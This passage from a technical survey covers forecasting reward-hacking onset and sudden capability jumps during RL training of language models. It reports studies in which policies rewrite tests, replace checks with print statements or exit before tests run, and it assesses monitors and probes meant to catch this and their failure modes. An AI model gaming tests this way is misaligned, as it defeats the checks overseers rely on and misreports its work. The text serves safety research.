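- After about step 25, it went back to rewriting tests and replaced the checks with print statements, which can't fail. Successful hacks soon dominated.

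Both models showed this pattern with all five random seeds. Wu and Tang then made the problems easier. One model kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but the other, which solved fewer, did. They also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, and hacking returned sooner when the cap was lower.

No logistic curve fits a run like this. Counting only successful hacks would have shown almost nothing in the first phase, and counting only attempts would have shown an apparent recovery in the second. It's therefore worth logging attempted hacks, successful hacks and the honest pass rate separately. The pass rate matters because a drop in attempts is only weakly reassuring if the policy still can't solve the problems.

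### Rare behaviours that never take off

A rare behaviour can become rarer before the policy samples it, so Prime Intellect's conclusion that rare hacks are "just slow" doesn't always hold. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains how this happens to unusual correct solutions. A solution with a probability far below 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts per prompt, usually goes unsampled and gets no gradient. It then loses probability as training raises the probability of the solutions the policy did sample.

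Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured when this happens. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but after the key has failed a few times, it is better to switch to a hammer. They controlled how often the models saw this switch before RL. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. RL also cut the small probability that the models had given it by between a quarter and a half.

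A count made before training predicted which runs would take off. If q is the chance that one rollout uses the behaviour and succeeds, and each group has N rollouts, then

expected successful groups = number of groups × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

When q varies between prompts, the expected number of successful groups is the sum of each group's chance of success. A run had an even chance of learning the behavior when this number was about 35, about a one in ten chance when it was 10, and about a nine in ten chance when it was 80. The relationship also held for a switch that had seemed impossible to learn. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, compared with the 15.1 predicted from the count.

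Suppose an exploit succeeds in 0.1% of rollouts, and each step has 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Each prompt's group of rollouts then has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and the expected number of successful groups reaches 35 after about 140 steps. The figure of 35 changed with the learning rate, the optimizer and the model size. In the 100 steps of the "Tuesday" run, the expected number was at most 20, so its takeoff may have been partly luck.

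The hammer was a correct action, but an exploit that earns the same reward should behave the same way. So a short run with no sign of a known exploit is only weak evidence that a longer run with the same settings will avoid it.

### Why the peak in variance comes too late

Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied among rollouts on the same prompt. This variance peaked within two steps of takeoff in every run that hacked, so it might seem like a useful alarm.

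The timing follows from the variance formula for pass/fail returns given earlier. If a share h of rollouts earns the hidden reward, the variance of that reward is h(1 − h), which is highest when half of the rollouts hack. On a logistic curve, the hacking rate also grows in proportion to h(1 − h), so the variance peaks when hacking is spreading fastest. In the real runs, "silver" appeared in 34% to 58% of rollouts at the peak, so anyone reading a handful of them would already have noticed it.

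The variance starts rising earlier, but at low hacking rates it is almost equal to the hacking rate h. When h is 0.02, the variance is 0.0196. It therefore adds nothing to a direct count of the exploit, and computing it requires the same detector.

A team that doesn't know about the exploit can compute only the variance of the total reward, which peaks when half of all rollouts pass, whether honestly or not. If 30% of honest rollouts pass, the variance peaks at a hacking rate of about 29%, reached at step 182 on the invented curve. If 60% of honest rollouts pass, the variance only falls as the exploit spreads. Ordinary learning produces the same changes in variance.

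### Autocorrelation as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a different statistical sign that an abrupt change is coming. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so each measurement becomes more similar to the one before it. Lag-1 autocorrelation measures this similarity. At a value of 0.2, only a fifth of a disturbance remains after one step, whereas at 0.9 it takes six or seven steps for the disturbance to shrink by half.

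Chauhan's (2025) blog post *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* applies this idea to RL on maths problems. Chauhan tracks the hacking rate at five difficulty levels, removes the trend, and raises an alarm when the autocorrelation in a sliding window exceeds 0.7.

| What the reward scored | Precision | Recall | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 1.00 | 0.33 | 700 |
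| Each reasoning step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,600 |
| A fixed mix of both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,833 |
| A mix that depends on difficulty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,800 |

The perfect precision is based on very few cases. The post lists eight onsets across the four kinds of reward and the five difficulty levels, and the recall figures imply that the alarm caught six of them. Six correct alarms out of six are compatible with a true precision of about 60%. The alarm did worst when the reward scored only final answers, which is the most common setup and the one where hacking was worst. There it apparently caught one onset of three. It's also unclear how much of this came from training real models, because the onsets go up to step 8,000 but the one run that the post describes as real training in this comparison lasted 50 steps.

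Another problem is that if hacking grows logistically, its odds grow by the same factor at every step, so the policy has no tipping point to approach. Autocorrelation could still rise, because while hacking is very rare, most of the variation in its measured rate is counting noise, which is independent from step to step. As hacking becomes more common, real changes outweigh the noise and successive measurements become more alike. Autocorrelation would then be only an indirect estimate of the hacking rate, which Chauhan's method already has to measure.

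### Simulating a run in advance

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, predicts the onset of reward hacking before a run begins. Their 325 GRPO runs covered 33 training recipes on two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the policy could write its own version of the function that tested its code, while in the rest it could pass by memorizing the examples shown in the prompt.

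For each training prompt, SimHack stores the probability that a rollout is correct, a hack, or anything else. A simulated step works like this:

1. Draw random outcomes for the prompts that the recipe schedules at that step.
2. Weight each correct or hacking outcome by how its reward compares with the others on the same prompt, as GRPO does.
3. Shift the log-odds of correct answers and hacks on every prompt. One part of the shift scales the change that training has already made to that prompt, and the other adds a new push.

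The simulator learns from real runs how strongly an outcome on one prompt affects the others. This lets a hack spread in the simulation to prompts where the policy has never tried it. To forecast a new recipe, Deng and colleagues measure the starting model's behaviour on each prompt, then run 100 simulations.

They fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, forecast eight recipes for the larger one, and compared these forecasts with the five-run medians described earlier.

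| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Error score for the early end of the onset distribution | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulator can predict onset more accurately than five real runs because onset varies so much between seeds. But SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most to a team that wants to stop in time. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, probably because its runs never reached onset and so all counted as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

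SimHack also helps explain why the starting rate alone predicts onset poorly. In the logistic formula, halving the starting rate from 1% to 0.5% delays onset by only 15%, while halving k doubles the time to onset. Prime Intellect kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the word, so the starting rate mattered a lot. Changing the learning rate, prompt order or number of rollouts also changes k.

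In Deng and colleagues' runs, hacking started earlier with more rollouts per prompt, but the total number of rollouts grew too. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues held the total fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups, and they found that larger groups made takeoff less likely.

Deng and colleagues used SimHack's forecasts to pick four prompt orders, then trained real models with them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the rate of honest solutions before onset was slightly higher. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to relatively early hacking. This may be because the hard problems are then grouped late in the run, when there are few honest successes to compete with an exploit.

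Collecting the ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less compute than three runs of the larger model. But the reference runs must use the same pool of prompts, and a detector has to label their hacks, so SimHack can't forecast an exploit that nobody has found yet. Deng and colleagues tested only small models with two loopholes, so it's uncertain how well forecasts would transfer to a much larger model that finds different exploits.

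### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Direct counting stops working when an exploit is very rare. If an exploit appears once in a million rollouts, a team would need millions of rollouts to see whether its rate is rising. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to get around this with importance sampling, which samples the rare event more often and then corrects the estimated rate for the oversampling.

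The method starts the policy's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, then lets the policy continue. Each successful exploit counts in proportion to how likely the policy was to write that opening by itself:

estimated rate = average of (1 if the rollout exploits, otherwise 0) × (policy's probability of the opening / probability under the model that wrote it)

For example, suppose the openings are 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the model that wrote them, and 20% of them lead to an exploit. The estimated rate is then 0.2 / 10,000, or 1 in 50,000.

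The openings have to be text the policy would plausibly produce, or the correction makes the estimate tiny. To get such openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then had the copy generate reasoning and used the first few words as openings. These were much more natural than openings from an unrelated model, and led to exploits about eight times as often as openings written by Claude.

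The estimates were still far too low early in training.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The main reason appears to be that early exploits were accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of them came from reasoning with no exploit-related words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17% at checkpoint 44. The openings all pointed the policy towards deliberate cheating, so they missed how most early exploits happened. Searching early reasoning for signs of intent can miss these exploits too, because the policy can earn reward from an exploit before it writes anything about one.

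The trend in the estimates was a better predictor than their level. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used it to predict whether each type of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. The six cases that did all had higher slopes than the ten that didn't.

That result is weaker than it sounds. All the models learned through supervised fine-tuning (imitating examples), not RL. One model was trained on exploits and the control models on unrelated data, so the task was mostly to tell which model had seen exploits. Only two of the ten negative cases came from the exploit-trained model. EleutherAI acknowledges these limits. The results table also omits the most obvious baseline, the trend in directly counted exploits.

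### Questioning the policy about exploits

A policy may understand an exploit before using it often. Beigi and colleagues test for this understanding, which they call Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME). Their PRIME score led sustained hacking by about 40 steps in the averaged curves discussed earlier.

Their main model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, trained with GRPO on programming problems. The tests had three loopholes: the program could return an object that claims to equal anything, exit before the tests ran, or change the test software's configuration file. At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same set of submitted programs and asked three questions about each:

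- Does this program solve the problem?
- Would a limited set of tests accept it?
- Is there a specific way it could pass the tests without solving the problem?

Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks on which the policy gets at least 4 on each of the three answers.

The ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, the ability to predict whether the tests would pass at step 47, and the ability to explain the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking began at step 164. The first ability gives the earliest warning, but it is probably the least specific, since a policy that was getting better at programming without hacking might also get better at judging programs.

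The policy's reasoning also changed. At step 40, it described 82% of the known hacks it considered as correct solutions. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. This fits EleutherAI's finding that early exploits look accidental and later ones deliberate.

The researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by current hacking rate and PRIME score. The earlier comparison covered only those with little current hacking. The table gives each group's average hacking rate 20 steps later.

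| Current hacking rate | Low PRIME score | Medium PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

This is the best evidence in this section that a measurement of the policy can reveal more than its current behaviour. A policy with little visible hacking and a high score later hacked more than one with a lot of visible hacking and a low score. Onset was more than 60 steps away at a score near 0.15, about 40 steps away at 0.35, and about 20 steps away at 0.55.

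However, checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 200 checkpoints are much less evidence than 200 runs. The score also depends on a set of known hacks. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes during a run, the policy switched to the third, and its ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of it did. This suggests that the questions can track a policy as it switches between listed exploits, but it doesn't show that they would detect an unlisted one.

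A high score also doesn't mean that hacking is coming. When the researchers switched a hacking policy to a reward based on the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. An alarm based on the score would have kept going off even though the policy now rarely hacked. But the alarm would have indicated a real risk. When the researchers restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

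### Reading activations

Questioning a policy works only if it answers openly, so researchers also look for signs of hacking in its activations. They usually use a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. A high value suggests that the property being probed for is present.

Beigi and colleagues found a direction in activation space for each of their three abilities by comparing cases where the policy's answers scored high with cases where they scored low. Activations along these directions changed at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the answers did. But the researchers computed the directions from the policy at step 200, after hacking had taken over, so a team monitoring a new run would need to take them from an earlier run that had already hacked. The directions do seem to capture something relevant to hacking, because removing all three from the activations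 cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy.

A small arithmetic experiment gave a less encouraging result. A 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO on sums, using a faulty checker that also accepted one wrong answer, which appeared in the prompt. The model went from never copying that answer to always copying it in about five steps. A linear probe separated hacks from honest answers with a ROC-AUC of 0.998, but checking whether the response matched the number in the prompt identified hacks correctly every time. Before the model had written anything, the probe's ROC-AUC was 0.565, little better than chance.

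These results are compatible because the two kinds of probe measure different things. The arithmetic probe detected a hack that was already obvious in the output, so it added no information. Beigi and colleagues' probes measure what the policy's activations encode about a program someone else wrote, which the policy's own rollouts may not show. An activation probe should therefore outperform a simple check of the output before anyone relies on it.

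Researchers can build a probe without examples of hacking, which helps when the exploit is unknown. Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, where one sentence in each pair described an easy but illegitimate solution. The direction separated hacking rollouts from others with a ROC-AUC of 0.97. However, the average score along this direction rose at the same time as the hacking rate, so it doesn't give early warning.

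In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) studied when signs of reward hacking appear within a response. They fine-tuned three models on examples of reward hacking and trained a classifier on their activations. In Llama the signal was strongest early in the model's reasoning, while in Qwen it built up towards the end. A monitor that reads only the first few hundred tokens could therefore work on one model and fail on another. These models learned to hack from examples, so the study doesn't show when the signal would appear during an RL run.

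Activations can also give warning within a single long episode. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and used the difference in activations between the two as a measure of "task badness". They gave models that had finished training coding tasks with contradictory tests, which could be passed only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness began to differ between cheating episodes and honest failures about five turns before the model first edited a test. Artificially reducing task badness lowered the cheating rate on one task from 97% to 39%, so it is probably one of the causes of the cheating.

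The rise in task badness distinguished episodes with cheating from those without, with a ROC-AUC of 0.77, but no fixed level did. Of the episodes without cheating, 73% at some point reached the level at which other episodes turned to cheating. An alarm would have to compare each episode with its own earlier turns, and it would still raise many false alarms. The relation also differed between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in every failing episode, whether or not the model cheated.

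A team may be able to detect reward hacking from the weight updates, without a list of exploits. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the main directions of the updates changed much more in hacking runs than in clean ones on maths problems. Keeping the updates close to the directions from a clean run delayed the hacking. To use these changes in direction as an early warning, a team would need to know whether they happen before the exploit spreads or only as it spreads.

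## Anticipating new long-horizon behaviour

An RL run can also change abruptly because the policy starts to finish long tasks it had always failed. A chart of whole-task success often shows this as a sudden jump, even when the policy has been improving steadily for hundreds of steps. Measures of partial success can show the improvement earlier, but they aren't reliable forecasts because some policies make partial progress and never solve the full task.

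### Why steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has 50 independent steps, the policy gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake fails the task. The policy then succeeds with probability p^50. Increasing p from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the success rate from 0.5% to 8%, which is barely visible on a success chart, while the smaller increase from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it from 36% to 61%.

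Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen rate s:

longest task = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, the answer is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 14 at 0.95, 34 at 0.98 and 69 at 0.99.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that jumps can come from the choice of metric, because exact-match accuracy can change abruptly while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this explains some reported jumps but not all, since later studies found sharp changes in continuous measures too.

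In RL, progress also really does speed up, because the policy learns from the successes it samples. If training adjusts the log-odds of a correct step, the slope of the success rate for an L-step task is

slope = L × p^L × (1 − p)

For a 50-step task, the slope is 14 times as large at p = 0.98 as at p = 0.90. A policy that rarely succeeds therefore improves slowly at first, and each improvement speeds up the next.

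### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent and that the policy never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which implies an average accuracy of at most about 95% per turn.

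Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history to vary the number of mistakes in it. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself caused some of the decline. Adding mistakes to the history lowered accuracy further, except in models trained to reason before answering.

If mistakes cause more mistakes, a policy that makes fewer early errors also does better at later steps. Whole-task success could therefore rise more sharply than p^50 does.

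Other departures from the formula make success higher than expected. An agent with a step accuracy of 0.95 that corrects half of its mistakes has an effective accuracy of 0.975, which raises success on 50-step tasks from 8% to 28%. Success is also higher when accuracy varies between tasks. If step accuracy is 0.99 on half of the tasks and 0.91 on the other half, the average is still 0.95, but the policy finishes 31% of 50-step tasks. Average step accuracy is therefore a rough guide to long-task success rates, and its trend is probably more useful.

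### Sudden learning in DELTA

The clearest example of a jump during RL on a language model comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They built DELTA, a set of programming problems for testing whether RL can teach a model something it couldn't do before. The main experiment uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in its training data. In the family they studied most, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

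The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO training with a pass/fail reward made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce.

Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. This partial credit rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.
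2. The reward switched to pass/fail. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Success then climbed suddenly to nearly 100%.

Based on the researchers' computing-time figures, 450 steps take about 32 hours on 16 GPUs. A team that knew the change was coming would have plenty of time to prepare.

The published curves show only the share of programs that passed every test and the average share of tests passed. Partial credit rose first but levelled off hundreds of steps before the jump. Sun and colleagues don't report entropy, KL divergence, gradient norm or response length during the plateau. They used GRPO, so there was no value model to examine. They also set the KL penalty to zero and list a single random seed, so the 450 steps could easily have been 300 or 600 in another run.

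Describing a success rate as "below 1%" also omits its order of magnitude, which may be the most useful information. Each step had 768 rollouts, so a rate of 0.01% means one success every 13 steps, while 0.9% means seven per step. Growth from the first rate to the second would be a clear warning. It would show on a logarithmic axis, but both rates look like zero on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

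The jump also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model, with another Manufactoria family, and with programs that simulate bouncing balls, where success rose to 70% around step 200. Sun and colleagues call it grokking, a word that originally described networks that memorise their training examples and only much later start to generalise. The comparison is loose, because before the jump the policy here was failing on its training problems too.

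On a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit also rose a little and levelled off, but the policy never solved a puzzle. Someone watching partial credit alone would have seen a similar pattern in both runs.

### How easier tasks end a plateau

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer an explanation for both the plateau and the jump. They analyse a small transformer that can already perform every single step of a task and must learn to chain L of them together. With a reward only for the final answer, the push that training gives the model is proportional to

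Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

Here Δ is roughly the probability of taking the correct step minus the probability of taking an unrelated one, so the formula has the same form as the slope above. At Δ = 0.9, the training signal from five-step problems is about 115 times as strong as that from 50-step problems. The short problems therefore provide nearly all the signal at first, and training on them keeps improving the model's internal features long after their own reward has stopped rising. Once those features are good enough, the model starts to solve the long problems, which quickly become the main source of training signal.

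In the theory, if a run contains problems of many lengths with small gaps between them, performance at each length starts to improve soon after performance at the previous one. If the gaps are large, performance at the next length stays near zero for a long time and then jumps.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training two Qwen models to multiply numbers with the same number of digits. The smaller model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. In runs that mixed digit lengths with small gaps between them, accuracy rose on one length after another. In runs with large gaps, accuracy on the next length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

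This is useful for forecasting because it shows that the first thing to check is whether the policy is improving on slightly easier versions of the task. It also means that a plateau is weak evidence in either direction, because a run that is about to jump and a run that will stay at zero can have the same success curve until the jump.

### Comparing the candidate signals

The table shows how several measures would change if all steps were independent and equally hard.

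| Success per step | Success on the 50-step task | Success on a 10-step version | At least one success in 128 attempts at the 50-step task | Average steps completed before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.03% | 20% | 4% | 5.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 35% | 48% | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 60% | nearly 100% | 17.5 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 82% | nearly 100% | 31.2 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 90% | nearly 100% | 39.1 |

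**Shorter versions of the task** give the most direct forecast. Under these assumptions, success on 50 steps is the 10-step success rate raised to the fifth power. But the short version has to be hard enough. Five-step success rates of 95%, 99% and 99.8% all make the task look solved, but they predict 0.6%, 37% and 82% success on a 500-step task. With 200 test problems, a measured rate of 99% has a standard error of 0.7 points, and a range of one standard error either way gives forecasts from 18% to 74%. It's better to use several lengths and extrapolate only from the longest the policy sometimes completes.

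A short version of a task also has to require the same skills as the full task. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained either on single insertions and deletions in data structures or on long sequences that mixed the two. Training on single operations brought little or no gain on the mixed sequences, because the models hadn't learned to switch between operations and carry the result forward. Success on isolated steps can therefore rise without any improvement on the whole task.

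DELTA has a similar example. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on the target family. Training on the intermediate family about matching patterns led to near-complete success on the target, which is also about finding patterns, but training on the one about reading colours as binary numbers didn't. A team that had tracked the second family as a stand-in for the target would have wrongly expected a jump in performance on the target.

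Measuring **success in many attempts** makes the change visible earlier, as the table shows. It doesn't require judging which shorter task is relevant, but testing 100 problems with 128 attempts each takes 12,800 rollouts, about as many as 17 training steps in DELTA. A version that needs less compute uses the training rollouts and counts how many different prompts the policy has solved at least once in the last 50 steps.

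**Milestones** are intermediate results that a program can check, such as whether an agent has found the file that contains a bug. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of maths problems into one prompt and logs, at each training step, how often the policy gets the value from the first problem and how often it solves the whole prompt. If the first rate rises while the second stays flat, the difficulty lies in the second half. Milestones are informative when every successful solution has to pass through them, but otherwise they can miss a policy that solves the task in a different way.

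**Partial credit** is easier to collect but harder to interpret, because a program that passes more tests isn't always closer to passing all of them. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is correct, but it may be no closer to a solution than one that passes none. This could be why partial credit levelled off so early in DELTA.

Turning milestones or partial credit into rewards worked for Sun and colleagues, but it doesn't always work. *What Broke & Why* warns that simple rewards for each turn can make a tool-using agent up to 14 percentage points worse when they don't match the quality of its actions. A measure also becomes a less trustworthy monitor once it is part of the reward, for the same reason that a second evaluator does once the policy trains against it.

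**Episode length** can rise or fall as an agent improves. It rises if a mistake ends the episode, as in the last column of the table, and falls if the agent can keep trying until it runs out of turns. The same guide describes an agent that went from 56 turns with no correct actions to 28 turns with all actions correct after its developers fixed the per-turn rewards. Length alone is therefore a weak indicator of capability, but it is worth plotting separately for successful and failed episodes.

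### What a value model can learn from rare successes

In principle, a value model could provide a milestone measure without anyone defining milestones. If it has learned which unfinished episodes are going well, its predictions at intermediate states should rise as the policy gets better at the remaining steps.

The value model has very few successes to learn from. When 0.5% of rollouts succeed, a group of 16 contains no success 92% of the time (0.995^16 = 0.92). GRPO learns nothing about the task from such a group. A value model can train on it, but every target is 0, so the model mostly learns to predict failure everywhere. Predicting 0.005 for every rollout gives a mean squared error of only 0.005, so the value loss would look excellent.

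Over many batches, a value model could still learn that later states reached without a mistake are better than others. With a step accuracy of 0.90, a policy that has made no mistakes in 25 steps has a 7% chance of finishing all 50 correctly, and after 40 correct steps the chance is 35%. In a batch of 768 rollouts, about 55 would still be correct halfway through, and about four of those would succeed.

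Explained variance would hardly show it. In this example, even a perfect value model would have an explained variance of 0 at the start of the task, 0.07 halfway through and 0.35 after 40 steps. Measurements of explained variance would also be very noisy with only four successes per batch. So a low explained variance, like the one in EVPO's early Sokoban training, is normal while successes are rare and doesn't show that the policy is stuck.

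Predictions at a fixed set of intermediate states would be more useful. A team could save 100 states from the middle of successful episodes, then plot the value model's average prediction for them at every step. Restarting the current policy from those states and counting how often it finishes would be better still, because this directly measures what the value model is trained to estimate, and it also works with GRPO. This tests a shorter version of the task, with the advantage that the remaining steps are exactly the ones the full task needs.

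Randomness in the environment may make values even harder to estimate. In *RAGEN*, a study of RL for agents that act over several turns, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found PPO more stable than GRPO on Sokoban but less stable on FrozenLake. They suggest that state values are hard to learn in FrozenLake because its slippery surface makes moves unpredictable. This explanation may not hold across setups, since PPO reached higher scores than GRPO on both games in the EVPO experiments.

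### Reward spread and gradient norms in agent training

The *RAGEN* experiments tracked several signals before and during a failure, so they are often relevant to early warning. Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on four tasks, with 8 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt in each batch. Many runs improved at first and then collapsed into what Wang and colleagues call an Echo Trap, where the agent repeats the same phrases and reasoning whatever the situation.

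They report that the spread of rewards often changed before the average reward did.

| PPO run | Reward spread | Average reward | Gradient norm spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | drops sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
| Bandit (choosing between two uncertain options) | lowest around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | step 110 |

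Reward spread gave 50 steps of warning on FrozenLake and none on Sokoban. Spikes in the gradient norm came during or after the collapse, and Wang and colleagues describe them as a sign that the run is unlikely to recover. They chose these readings after seeing the full curves, so the lead times describe past runs rather than the results of a tested alarm.

These signals give early warning of a collapse but not of a new skill. The reward spread in FrozenLake fell when the policy was performing almost perfectly, and rewards become more alike when nearly every rollout succeeds. A new skill would first raise the spread above zero, but with pass/fail rewards the spread gives no information beyond a count of successes.

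The gradient norm is also a poor guide to whether a policy on a plateau is learning. *RAGEN-2* separates the part of the gradient that comes from rewards from the part that comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. On prompts where all rollouts get nearly the same reward, the reward part is small but the KL and entropy part does not shrink. The gradient norm can therefore look normal when almost none of the update comes from the task reward.

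This can do damage during a long plateau. In the *RAGEN-2* experiments, the agents' reasoning drifted towards templates that no longer depended on the problem. Entropy stayed stable because the wording still varied. *RAGEN-2* detected the drift by taking a piece of reasoning and computing how likely the policy would be to write it for each prompt in the batch. If the prompt that produced the reasoning usually gives it the highest probability, the reasoning depends on the problem. With 64 prompts, complete drift would reduce the share of correct matches to chance, or about 1.6%.

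A measure of this dependence had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. The 0.39 correlation is too weak to forecast final performance, but the measure helps distinguish plateaus where the policy is still working on the problems from those where it has stopped.

### Forecasting a jump and detecting one

Detecting a jump once successes have started to multiply is much easier than forecasting it while the policy still almost never succeeds. The formula for the slope gives a rough idea of how much warning detection can provide.

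Suppose the log-odds of a correct step grow at a rate proportional to that slope, and the policy starts with a step accuracy of 0.85 on a 50-step task. Its success rate then takes about seven times as long to rise from 0.03% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. If the first rise takes 700 training steps, the second takes about 100. An alarm at 0.1% instead of 1% would give roughly 350 training steps of warning before the 50% mark, about 3.5 times as much. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the difference would probably be smaller in practice.

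A success rate of 0.1% is measurable, since 768 rollouts per step would produce about eight successes in ten steps. A simple alarm would count successes over a moving window and plot the count on a logarithmic axis. The first few successful rollouts would also be worth reading, because the first "success" on a task that a policy has always failed could be an exploit.

Before a policy first succeeds at a task, forecasts have to rely on shorter tasks, milestones, the policy's internals, or a copy of the policy that has been given some help. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on a target task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than usual. By measuring how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

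A similar test might work during an RL run. A team could copy a checkpoint every few hundred steps, train the copy briefly with partial credit or easier problems, and see whether it starts to solve the long task. If each successive copy needs less training to get there, the main run is probably getting closer to solving the task too. This is plausible because Sun and colleagues found that the jump came earlier when they added past successes to later batches or showed the model its failed tests. Nobody seems to have tested whether the method can forecast the jump.

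### A new skill or better use of an old one

A jump in success can mean that the policy has learned something new or that it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. Suppose the starting model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. RL might raise this to 90% in a few dozen steps, which would look like a sudden new ability. But given 128 attempts, the starting model would have had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once.

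Testing the starting model with many attempts is therefore a good way to anticipate the second kind of jump. It takes one evaluation before training, and any task with a success rate above zero is a candidate for rapid improvement. DELTA's puzzles counted as novel under this test because all 12,800 attempts failed. But that result is compatible with an average success rate of about 0.02%, so the skill was extremely rare but not necessarily impossible.

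Studies disagree about whether RL can combine simpler skills that a model already has to solve tasks at which the model has never succeeded. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model individual functions such as f and g but never showed it f(g(x)). RL then taught the model to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* concludes that a task can be within reach even if the model has never produced a full solution.

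*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite result for problems that chain several calculations. If the earlier fine-tuning data included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. If the data contained only the separate calculations, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives a possible reason for the difference. Its models learned from chains of three functions and were then tested on longer ones. RL on three-function chains improved performance on four-function chains much more than RL on single functions did, apparently because the chains also teach models how to pass a result from one function to the next. A model may need some experience of combining steps before RL can build on it.

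A forecasting checklist of component skills should also test the simplest combination of them, such as two steps in a row. A model that sometimes completes two steps in a row is a much better candidate for a jump in performance than one that can only do each step separately, which may stay on a plateau.

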